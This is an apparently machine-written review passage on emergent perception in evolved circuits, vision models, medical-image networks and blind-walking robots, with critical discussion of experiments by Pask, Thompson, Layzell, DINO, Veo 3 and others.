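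Pask published an account of the work in 1959, but the most vivid description comes from his collaborator Stafford Beer, who wrote in 2001 about a night in 1956 or 1957. The two men had lowered a microphone from a window into Baker Street in London to pick up the traffic, and Pask, watching the dish, said, "It's growing an ear." Beer couldn't remember exactly how they had rewarded it. Bird and Di Paolo say that clear information about the experiments is lacking and that they know of no independent replication.

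Beer's story also leaves it unclear how the sound reached the threads. If the microphone's signal entered the dish as an electric current, the microphone was the sensor and the threads had only learned to filter its signal. A replication would need to settle this. It should also compare a trained dish with one whose threads grew without reward, since vibration would affect the threads in both.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

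Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, left a much fuller record of his experiment. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes how he used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged by software. He wanted a circuit to produce a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz (1,000 cycles per second) or 10 kHz, and a steady low voltage for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit could use at most 100 of the chip's cells, each of which reacts in a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), around 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time.

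Thompson found the circuit with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits, and tested every one on the real chip. In each round, the highest-scoring configurations had the most offspring, with random changes. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier experiments, in which Thompson recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. He stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements.

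The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, it mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, it separated the tones except for some rapid glitches, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as he could constant without harming performance. Only 32 cells were needed. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests that they affected neighbouring cells through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

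Later measurements explained part of the timing. The output changes only when the input drops from high to low. While the input is high, the cells settle within about 20 nanoseconds and then stop switching. But within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output reflects how long the input was high, so something else in the chip must be changing slowly. Bird and Layzell suggest that it may be parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of a circuit's parts to store small amounts of charge. A charge that slowly builds up or drains away could act as a timer.

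The circuit gained a way to measure time, using physical effects that digital designers normally try to make irrelevant. The tones still reached it through an input that Thompson had chosen, so it didn't gain a new source of input from the outside world.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted to avoid them. He built a board with software-controlled switches that could connect 10 transistors (components usually used as switches or amplifiers) in a huge number of ways. As in Thompson's experiment, a genetic algorithm tested each candidate circuit on the real hardware.

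A random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate. If only oscillation had earned points, the first generation would have given selection almost nothing to work on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even if it was just noise. The fitness function, which is the rule that computes the score, was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f > 60 Hz

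fitness = a, if f ≤ 60 Hz.

Here a is the amplitude (strength) of the output and f its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken across 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest frequencies among the samples are f_min and f_max, f_target is 25 kHz, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when f equals f_target, and the ratio is larger when the frequency is steadier. For example, a signal that averages 25 kHz but varies between 20 and 30 kHz has two-thirds the frequency score of a perfectly steady one.

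This formula does not depend on where the signal comes from. Layzell had anticipated only one of the stray signals in the room, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity. The 60 Hz cut-off stopped that hum from earning points for frequency.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, which displays a voltage over time, they weren't oscillating stably. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

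To receive radio, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that does not drain away a faint signal. The copper tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. They were connected to an open switch, whose impedance (opposition to current) of at least 100 million ohms kept the signal from draining away. The transistors then amplified the signal. Because the score rewarded amplifiers from the start, selection could favour such a circuit before it produced anything near the right frequency.

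Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance by bringing a hand close to the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person was earthed. This shows that the circuits were sensitive to electrical influences around them, but is only indirect evidence that they were receiving radio signals from computers. Shielding the board or switching off the nearby computers would have been a better test, and the paper reports neither. The explanation is still plausible, and Bird and Layzell say only that it "seems" to be what happened.

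*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) describes the experiment again. An editing error made the article say that the researchers had used the tracks as an aerial, and the journal printed a correction saying that the circuits had. The correction matters because the case for calling this a new sensor depends on nobody having designed the tracks to receive anything.

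Bird and Layzell consider the radio only the second device, after Pask's, to have constructed a new sensor in a way comparable to natural evolution. Its output depended on radio waves, so it had a perceptual capacity in the minimal sense. But it used the waves only to produce the oscillating signal its task required, not to find anything out. Pask's device would be a more impressive case if the reports are right, because its reward depended on telling two sounds apart.

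### Circuits that depended on the room

Other circuits besides the radio also relied on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to zero volts, and they stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. Reloading such a circuit onto the board made it work whether or not the iron was on, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Bird and Layzell think the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only this order produced.

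The circuits were also sensitive to small differences between components. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but at 23.5°C and 43°C its output for one of the tones was no longer steady. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

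The damage from the move was easy to repair. Another member of Thompson's final population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Each candidate would be scored on all of the chips, so that a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one would score badly. He thought this had a good chance of working.

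Bird and Layzell compare their circuits to organisms that live in very stable environments and become specialised to them. They add that constraining the search would make circuits easier to understand but would lose the possible advantages of unconventional designs, including new sensors.

Thompson's proposal would probably also have eliminated the radio. If Layzell had tested every circuit in several rooms, including some without computers, the radios would have lost their points for frequency in those rooms. A new sensor can survive this kind of selection only if what it detects is useful across the conditions tested. That seems a reasonable requirement for a practical sensor, but it makes new sensors harder to find.

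### Could a simulation do the same?

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new sensor. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each simulated sensor and leave out most of the world to keep the computation manageable. Evolution can then select only from the interactions the programmer included. For example, a simulation of Layzell's board could not have produced the radio unless someone had thought to include radio waves from computers and a way for the tracks to pick them up.

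Bird and colleagues say the two physical devices succeeded because they were in the physical world, their basic parts had no fixed function, and those parts were sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. They compare the states of a robot's sensors and motors to the letters of an alphabet. Learning or simulated evolution can combine these letters into new words, whereas a device that constructs a new sensor adds a letter. But they also say it is undecided whether a purely computational process could add one.

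Layzell's oscilloscope work supports the argument as a claim about practice. One of his circuits worked in simulation when he represented the oscilloscope as a resistance, but he knew to include it only because he had seen what happened when he unplugged the real one. His simulations of the later oscillators failed to oscillate, even with all the parasitic capacitance he expected the real circuits to have.

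The argument is less convincing as a claim about what is possible in principle. A programmer could simulate the general laws of electromagnetism and apply them to everything in the laboratory, instead of listing particular stimuli and sensors. A radio might then evolve in the simulation. Simulated agents have already exploited features of their simulators' physics that the programmers overlooked. The obstacle is the amount of computation. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands say in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that an adequate simulation may take as long as real trials, and may not be feasible at all when it has to model the detailed physics of semiconductors.

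### Simulated evolution of eyes

*What if Eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict Bird and Layzell. Its simulation evolved agents that began with a single eye containing one photoreceptor (light sensor). An outer loop mutated and selected the agents' genes. In an inner loop, each new agent learned its task from scratch by reinforcement learning, and the better it performed, the more likely it was to pass on its genes.

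The eyes that evolved depended on the task. Some agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, they had about eight to ten small eyes spread around the body, with four or five photoreceptors each. Like an insect's compound eye, this arrangement gives a wide view but little detail. Other agents had to distinguish food from two poisonous objects that differed from it only in the rotation of a fine surface pattern. They evolved two forward-facing eyes with much higher resolution, 15 by 15 pixels each. In a separate experiment, lenses evolved because they let an eye form a sharp image without blocking most of the light the way a small pinhole does.

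However, the researchers had decided in advance what could vary. The genes covered the number, position and field of view of the eyes, the number of photoreceptors, the size of the pupil, the optical element and its refractive index (how strongly it bends light), and the size of the neural network. These allow more than 10²⁰ combinations, all of them systems for detecting light. No agent could have evolved hearing, because the simulation provided no way to detect sound. MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* describes the researchers as starting from the parts of a camera, including sensors, lenses and apertures.

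The result is therefore compatible with Bird and Layzell's argument, but it also shows that their standard for novelty is very strict. An array of photoreceptors can detect which way a fine pattern is turned, while a single photoreceptor cannot, because it combines the light from its whole field of view into one reading. The array gives the agent information it did not have before, so it creates a new perceptual capacity, even though every part of it was on the programmer's list. In the alphabet comparison, the array is only a new word, but it can help the agent tell food from poison.

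Research on colour vision works within similar limits. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) simulates changes in the number of opsins, the light-sensitive proteins in the eye, and in the wavelengths they respond to. It presents the simulation as a way to test hypotheses about visual adaptation, not as a replay of evolutionary history. A fixed list of possibilities helps with this because researchers can change one pressure at a time and observe the effect.

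### Robots that change their sensors

Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, says that robotics has seen little work of this kind since Pask and Thompson, mainly because the physical material of a robot's sensors can't really change. Most research on evolving sensors has instead been limited to selecting their number, type, position or range from options that a designer supplied. Braccini mentions one robot arm that can reshape its tip by extruding thermoplastic adhesive, but considers the process expensive and too specific to its material and purpose.

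His own proposal is to put an extra layer, the metasensor, between the world and a robot's existing controller. The metasensor would have a range of additional physical sensors and an adaptive program that searches for a useful way to interpret their signals. The metasensor would pass the result to the controller in a form the controller already accepts. For example, if the robot had only light sensors, the metasensor would have to send its results as light. The robot could then respond to something new without changes to its own software, which would help if that software were inaccessible or too expensive to modify.

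Braccini reports no experiment with the metasensor, so it is unknown how well it would work. A designer would still have to install the extra sensors, and the program could find new uses only for signals those sensors pick up. Braccini recommends sensors that are as general as possible, such as an electric-field sensor covering 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. A robot with such a sensor might discover a useful signal that nobody had anticipated, much as Layzell's circuits did, but only within the band its designer had chosen.

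## What do vision models learn to perceive without being taught?

An ordinary photograph contains a lot of information that nobody labels, such as where one object ends and the next begins. Networks trained on photographs for another task often learn to encode some of this information because it helps them with that task.

### Why unrequested features help

Suppose a network has to restore one pixel that noise has wiped out of a picture. The pixel belonged either to a black bicycle frame (brightness 0) or to the white wall behind it (brightness 1), and training penalises the square of the network's error. If the two are equally likely, the best output is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25. If the surrounding pixels make it 90% likely that the pixel was wall, the best output is 0.9, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

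In general, the answer with the lowest expected penalty is the average brightness given the rest of the picture:

best answer = P(frame) × B(frame) + P(wall) × B(wall).

P is the probability that the pixel belonged to that object, and B is its expected brightness if it did. Unless the two brightnesses are equal, the best answer changes with these probabilities. A network can therefore approach the lowest penalty only if its output depends on which object the pixel belongs to, even though nobody has labelled the objects.

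The argument applies only to features that reduce the penalty. Who owns the bicycle makes no difference to the pixel, so denoising doesn't reward a network for encoding it. The argument also doesn't determine how the network gets its answer. The network might rely on the colour of a few neighbouring pixels without representing the bicycle as a whole, so researchers have to examine what a particular network has learned.

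### Object outlines in DINO

The best-known early example is DINO, a training method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues described in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). A vision transformer is a network that divides a picture into small square patches. In each layer, every patch takes in information from the others, and numbers called attention weights determine how much it takes from each. An extra unit, the summary token, collects information about the whole picture in the same way.

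DINO trains two copies of such a network, a teacher and a student, without labels. The teacher receives large crops of a photograph. The student receives both large and small crops, and training adjusts it to match the teacher's output. The teacher's connection strengths are a slowly updated average of the student's. If a small crop shows only a dog's ear, the student has to match the teacher's output for a crop that may show most of the dog. It does better if it encodes what crops of the same photograph have in common, which is often the main object.

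Caron and colleagues found that in DINO, a vision model trained without labels, the attention weights of the summary token in the last layer often outlined an object in the image. They kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared them with outlines drawn by people. The overlap was 45.9 out of 100 for DINO, 27.3 for the same kind of network trained on category labels, and 22.0 for one with random connection strengths. Training therefore produced most of the effect, whereas number-selective units also appear in untrained networks. The attention weights are also somewhat better evidence than a probe would give, because they are part of the network's own computation.

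Each layer produces several attention maps, and the comparison used the best one, which raised the scores. The training photographs came from ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture. Photographers had already centred the objects, which probably made it easier for the network to separate them from the background.

Such a by-product can deteriorate in later versions. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) was trained on 142 million pictures, and simple models trained on its internal activity did well at segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture) and depth estimation. But *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that its attention maps had stray peaks on empty patches of background. The network seemed to store information about the whole picture in these patches. Giving it a few spare tokens for this purpose made the maps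 clean again.

As DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained, it kept getting better at recognising whole pictures, but its representation of local detail got worse. The developers added a training term that keeps the similarities between image patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. Nobody had aimed for the ability to represent local detail in 2021, but DINOv3's developers deliberately protected it, so in that model it is no longer emergent in the strict sense.

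### Attention to a likely location

People can attend to one part of a scene without moving their eyes, as when a driver looks at the car ahead while monitoring the next lane. Psychologists call this covert attention. In 2025, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein examined networks that behave similarly although they contain no attention mechanism (*Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*).

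*How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025) describes a network trained to detect a tilted line that could appear on the left or right of a picture. A box also appeared on one side, and when there was a line, it was inside the box 80% of the time. The network received no instructions about the box, but after training it detected lines inside the box better than lines outside it.

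This is what one would expect from a system that uses probabilities well. Let L be the evidence for a line at one location, meaning how many times more probable the pixels there are if they contain a line than if they don't. The evidence for a line anywhere in the picture is then

0.8 × L(boxed side) + 0.2 × L(other side).

Suppose half of all pictures contain a line, and one side gives L = 4 while the other gives L = 0.5. If the stronger evidence is inside the box, the total is 3.3 and the probability that a line is present is 77%. If it is outside, the total is 1.2 and the probability is 55%. A perfect statistical observer would therefore also miss more lines outside the box, even with no limit on how much it can process. According to UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using CNN emergent attention mechanisms* (2025), the network performed comparably to such an observer.

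Srivastava and colleagues analysed all 1.8 million units of ten networks. In early layers, units responded either to a line or to a box. In later layers, some responded to the two together. Others added up evidence from both sides, and some were excited by a line and box on one side and inhibited by the same combination on the other.

The researchers then reanalysed recordings from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, in mice doing a similar task, and found cells of several of these kinds. Some became less active when a cue appeared. The original study of these mice, *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (Wang, Herman and Krauzlis, 2022), had instead emphasised increased activity at the cued location. The two findings are compatible if cells that become more active are more common. However, some of the networks' units combined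 adding and opposing across locations, and the mouse data contained no such cells.

Chapman and Denison doubt that this mechanism explains much of human attention. Someone waiting for a taxi can learn that it is red and immediately look for red cars, whereas the network needed training to learn which combinations of box and line were likely. People also do better at a location they were already attending to, even when a later signal makes it certain which location matters. Using the earlier cue would not help a network trained on that version of the task. This objection seems right, since the network learned a useful statistical rule but has no scarce resource to allocate. The rule did extend somewhat beyond the training examples. *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, an earlier paper by the team that trained the network, reported that the effect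 carried over to new cues.

### What Veo 3 can do on instruction

DINO and the line-detecting network each developed one or two abilities they weren't taught, while Veo 3 seems to have dozens. Wiedemer and colleagues analysed 18,384 videos generated by Veo 3, of which 744 came from 62 tasks they judged by eye and 17,640 from seven tasks with numerical scores. Each time, they gave the model a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second clip.

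In the tasks judged by eye, Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture in all twelve attempts and drew edges correctly in eleven. It marked out separate objects in only four and coloured a black-and-white picture properly in one. When asked for a video of a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, it nearly always showed the person using a tool, but only one of the twelve videos showed this without anything passing through the glass.

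The main numerical results allow ten attempts per picture.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection (out of 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist model |
| Segmentation (overlap out of 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image generator |
| Lining up the right number of animals | 93% | about 69% for guessing |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

The edge score probably understates what Veo 3 detects, because the model often outlined leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had not traced, and these counted as errors. The segmentation test was fairly easy, with 50 photographs of one to three large objects each, and a specialist model still did better. The animal result is less impressive than it looks. There were between one and nine animals, so a random guess at the number is right one time in nine, and ten guesses include a right answer 69% of the time.

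Allowing ten attempts and choosing the best frame both favour the model. An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames, so the segmentation score of 0.74 reflects the best of about 1,920 frames for each photograph. Nobody could find that frame without already having the correct outlines. Wiedemer and colleagues also report scores for the last frame, which a user could find, but these may be too low because Veo 3 tends to keep animating the scene after it has finished the task.

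The wording of the instruction strongly affects performance. In one test, Veo 3 had to complete a pattern of coloured squares so that the right half mirrored the left. Across ten instructions, its first-attempt success rate on random patterns ranged from 4% to 68%. The best instruction began by telling it to reflect the pattern "instantly", while the worst asked for a realistic animation that completed the pattern.

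Wiedemer and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on what the model can do. This is reasonable for judging whether Veo 3 can ever produce the right output, because a better instruction might always exist. But a user who gets one attempt and doesn't know which frame to choose will usually get worse results than those in the table.

The language model that rewrites users' instructions is a smaller problem here than for Sudoku, because a written instruction could hardly specify the position of every edge in a photograph. The video generator must have extracted the edges from the photograph.

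Veo 3 also failed at some basic perceptual tasks. When asked to turn a photograph into a depth map, it could separate foreground from background but could not show the gradations of distance between them. It coloured surfaces inconsistently when asked to show which way they faced.

### A less favourable test of Veo 3

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 instructions in 12 categories, including geometry, counting, charts and medical images. Each model made six videos per instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video, scored them from 0 to 4 on five criteria. The researchers averaged all the scores instead of choosing the best attempt.

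Veo 3 scored 1.45 out of 4, and the best model, OpenAI's Sora 2, scored 1.72. Veo 3 did best on spatial relations in real scenes (2.10) and worst on medical images (0.30), where even zooming in distorted the organs. It could usually find an object that stood out, but not one that was tiny or surrounded by clutter.

Guo and colleagues conclude that Veo 3 relies on surface patterns rather than general principles. Their scores don't establish this, because a low score can have several causes. For example, when Veo 3 had to count objects, it often moved or changed them during the video. It may have detected the objects correctly but failed to keep them unchanged. Its average score for following the instruction was only 0.54, compared with 1.89 for keeping the picture stable. These scores show that Veo 3 is a poor tool for such tasks, but they are weaker evidence about what its internal activity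 encodes.

The two studies are compatible because one selected the best outputs on mostly simple tasks, while the other averaged all outputs on harder ones. Together they suggest that Veo 3 has real but unreliable perceptual abilities, which work best on large, distinct objects. Both tested a 2025 version, and newer video models may do better.

### Did Vision Banana only need a format?

If a generator encodes more than it can express when instructed, a little training in how to express it should greatly improve its results. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* with Nano Banana Pro, a more advanced Google image generator. They continued training it on its original data, mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks, and called the result Vision Banana.

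Every answer is a picture that a program can convert into measurements. For segmentation, the instruction might ask for skateboards in pure yellow, and the program then collects the yellow pixels. Depth needs a more elaborate code. With the settings the researchers chose, a distance of d metres becomes a number between 0 and 1 according to

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)^(−2).

A distance of 1 metre gives 0.17, 10 metres gives 0.75 and 100 metres gives 0.99. Nearby distances therefore take up most of the scale, which makes sense because small differences matter more for a cup within reach than for a distant building. The number then determines a colour on a path from black to white along the edges of the cube of possible colours. The code is reversible, so the program can recover the distance in metres from the colour.

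Vision Banana beat specialist models on several standard tests. On Cityscapes, where a model assigns each pixel of a street scene to one of 19 categories such as road or person, its overlap score was 69.9, compared with 65.2 for Meta's segmentation model SAM 3. On four collections of photographs with known distances, its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for an average of 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for Depth Anything 3. Unlike Depth Anything 3, Vision Banana did not use information about the camera.

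Vision Banana's lead in depth estimation depends on one set of indoor photographs, where it scored 91.7% against 83.8% for Depth Anything 3. Without that set, Depth Anything 3 would have the higher average, 94.4% against 93.3%, and it was better on two of the four collections. On nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, Vision Banana scored 64.3%, while another specialist model, UniK3D, reached 84.0%.

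The comparisons also exclude models trained on the benchmark's own training pictures, one of which scores 84.2 on Cityscapes. Gabeur and colleagues use "zero-shot transfer" to mean only that a model has not trained on pictures from the same benchmark. Vision Banana had trained on examples of segmentation and depth estimation, so it did not perform these tasks from instructions alone.

Gabeur and colleagues infer that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations and that tuning only made them usable. Several facts support this. Vision tasks were a very small part of the training mixture. The tuned model, Vision Banana, generated images about as well as before, and human judges preferred its pictures 53.5% of the time and its edits 47.8% of the time. It also handled some combinations that the tuning had not explicitly covered, such as marking only the crescent-shaped croissants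 and giving each a different colour. Di and colleagues had also obtained depth maps from several generators without any tuning, so at least some of the ability can exist before tuning.

However, Vision Banana learned more than a format from the tuning examples. The depth examples came from computer-generated scenes with exact distances, so the model could learn how far away things usually are as well as how to colour them. The segmentation examples used labels that other models had produced for pictures from the web, so Vision Banana may have learned some of its skill at outlining objects from those models. Even a very small proportion of a huge training mixture can be a large number of examples.

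Tuning a whole network resembles using a very powerful probe, and Hewitt and Liang showed how much such a probe can learn on its own. A fair test would give the same tuning examples to comparable networks with different earlier training, or none, and measure how quickly each learned. A second test would score the untuned generator in a simpler format, for example by asking which of two marked points is nearer. If it already answered almost as well as Vision Banana, the ability must have existed before the tuning.

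The most likely explanation is that learning to generate images had already taught the network a lot about objects and geometry, and that tuning both improved this knowledge and made it possible to read out. Nobody has yet measured how much the image generation and the tuning each contributed.

### Signals in medical images that doctors had missed

The medical cases are different because researchers trained the networks directly on the label they wanted. But they didn't specify which visual cues the networks should use, and in some cases no doctor knew that the image contained a usable cue.

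In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues used photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. In two separate groups of patients, their network distinguished male from female with an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph from each sex, it ranked the two correctly 97% of the time. Eye doctors had no recognised way to do this. Maps of the regions that influenced the network show where a cue may be without identifying it. They highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula (the area responsible for sharp central vision).

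*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that correctly predicted sex for 86.5% of new photographs from the collection it had trained on and 78.6% of photographs from a different hospital. At that hospital, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of the macula. This is some further evidence that the fovea matters, although disease may also have made the photographs unusual in other ways.

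In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Özturan and colleagues used maps from a network to propose 14 differences between male and female eyes, then tested them on new photographs. Five held up in two rounds of testing, including that male eyes tended to have longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then taught 26 eye doctors to look for these features. The doctors had done no better than chance at telling them apart before the training, and they improved substantially afterwards, so people could see at least part of the signal once they knew what to look for.

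The X-ray results have been harder to explain. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays and other X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Radiologists know of no feature that would allow this. The researchers tested several possible proxies for race, but each predicted it poorly, with an AUC of 0.55 for body-mass index and 0.61 for the pattern of diseases. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

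These controls make some simple explanations unlikely, but a combination of weak cues could still predict race well. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray using pixel intensity counts*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested one possible source of the signal by discarding all the structure in each image and keeping only how often each shade of grey occurred. The best AUC from these counts was about 0.77, so overall brightness and contrast carry part of the signal but probably not all of it.

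*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) found that some of the signal networks use to predict race comes from how hospitals take and process X-rays. If staff use certain equipment settings or views more often for one group of patients, a network can learn to predict race by detecting those settings or views. Race is also a social category, so its statistical links with an image may come from hospitals and living conditions as much as from anatomy. The networks clearly detect something that predicts recorded race, but it is premature to call this a racial feature of the body.

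### Networks that treat noise as a bicycle

Networks are also insensitive to differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. A model metamer is an artificial picture or sound that produces nearly the same activity as a natural one in some layer of a network.

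To make each picture, the researchers recorded a network's response to a photograph, for example of a bicycle. They then started with random noise and gradually adjusted its pixels until the activity in a chosen layer matched the activity the photograph had produced. Since later layers receive nearly the same activity, the network also classifies the new picture as a bicycle. The researchers then asked people to assign each picture to one of 16 categories.

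People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but not most of those made from late layers, many of which looked like noise or meaningless texture. The same happened with networks trained on labels, self-supervised networks and networks that recognise speech. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their input made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but not fully recognisable. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks do not.

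A high score on photographs therefore doesn't show which feature a network detects. A network that picks out bicycles in photographs may be detecting some other property that bicycles share with certain patterns of noise, and so would also label those patterns as bicycles. Someone who uses it only to sort holiday photographs may never notice, because such patterns almost never occur in photographs.

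## Can a system perceive something it has no sensor for?

Some systems respond to things that none of their sensors measures, such as how slippery a floor is or where the walls are in a house they can't see. Processing a signal can't add information that the signal lacks (the data-processing inequality), but these features leave traces in signals that the systems do receive.

### Traces, memory and regularities

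Suppose a legged robot can measure only the movements of its own body. It has no instrument for friction, but a foot that slides moves the leg's joints differently from a foot that grips. Say that 10% of the ground is slippery, and that a foot slides on half of its steps there but on only one step in twenty elsewhere. After one slide, the odds that the ground is slippery are

P(slippery) / P(firm) × P(slide | slippery) / P(slide | firm) = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.5 / 0.05) = 1.11,

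which is a probability of 53%. A second slide multiplies the odds by ten again and raises the probability to 92%, if slides on the same kind of ground are independent. A controller that receives only the latest step can never get beyond 53%. Memory helps because a history of readings carries at least as much information as the last reading alone.

The first fraction in the formula is how common slippery ground is in general. The second depends on what has just happened to this robot. A robot could act on the first alone, for instance by always taking short steps because one floor in ten is slippery. It would then walk the same way on ice and concrete, so it would have no perceptual capacity for slipperiness.

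Detecting a fact is different from recalling a regularity. Someone who knows that fire engines are red can name the colour of the one outside with their eyes shut, but they will still say "red" if the fire brigade has painted this one yellow. Detection relies on regularities too, since the robot must have learned that slides go with slippery ground, but its answer also depends on a signal from the present case.

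### Robots that walk without cameras

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) built a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller used joint sensors and a unit that measures how the body moves and tilts, but no cameras or touch sensors in the feet. Its neural network received 100 readings from the last two seconds.

They trained it in simulation in two stages. First, reinforcement learning produced a "teacher" network that received exact facts about the terrain, including the height of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. Then a "student" network, which received only the body readings, learned to copy the teacher. Its training penalty was

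(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²,

where ā and a are the actions of the teacher and the student, and l̄ and l are their internal summaries of the terrain. To reduce the second term, the student had to infer from the robot's movements what the teacher had received directly.

The researchers then had the real robot walk across a wet whiteboard. A conventional controller lost its balance and fell, but the learned one kept going. The researchers also trained a decoder to estimate friction from the student's internal activity. The estimate dropped as soon as the first foot began to slip, stayed low while the robot crossed the board, and rose about two seconds after it returned to normal ground. The network's memory is also two seconds long, so the estimate may have risen only when the last slips were no longer in memory.

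The network therefore seems to detect a current feature of the floor. The decoder is imperfect evidence, because it had its own hidden layer and also received the robot's current readings, so it may have done some of the inference. Varying the length of the memory gives firmer evidence that the network uses what has just happened. Networks with a short memory failed more often at steps, particularly when the hind legs reached them. When the researchers pushed the robot sideways, a network with the full two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less than one with only the latest reading. Memory made little difference on even slopes, presumably because the body's tilt reveals the slope at every moment.

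The ability to infer friction is not strictly emergent, because the second term of the penalty trains for it. Lee and colleagues make a stronger claim about a reflex, which they say nothing in the training specified. When a foot catches on a step, the robot lifts it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 cm for one front foot instead of the usual 12.9 cm. Nobody wrote a rule for this, but the reward included a term for lifting each swinging foot clear of the ground around it, and the simulated steps were there partly to make feet catch, so the reflex is roughly what such training should produce.

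The robot's performance in conditions absent from its training is more impressive. The simulated ground was always rigid, yet the real robot crossed mud, snow and thick vegetation. Two robots completed four hour-long missions in an underground robotics contest without a failure. In vegetation, the decoder's output showed a force opposing the robot's motion. The simulation had no plants, but it had included external forces on the robot's body, so the drag of the branches resembled forces from the network's training.

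Lee and colleagues point out that the robot will walk off a cliff if someone tells it to. A cliff edge has no effect on the robot's joints until a foot goes over it, so a longer memory or better training couldn't help the robot detect the edge in time.

Later work has extended blind walking. *SLR* (2024) trained a controller without privileged information about the terrain and tested it on a commercial robot, the Unitree Go2, ten times on each kind of terrain. In the paper's own comparison, it outperformed several published controllers and the manufacturer's. This is better evidence that a network can learn to infer the terrain just by learning to walk. *SleepWalking* (2026) describes a two-legged robot that climbed real stairs using only body sensing, after training on randomly varied stair-like terrain. It notes that at least one later method needs an operator to detect stairs and specify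 whether the robot is on them or on regular ground.

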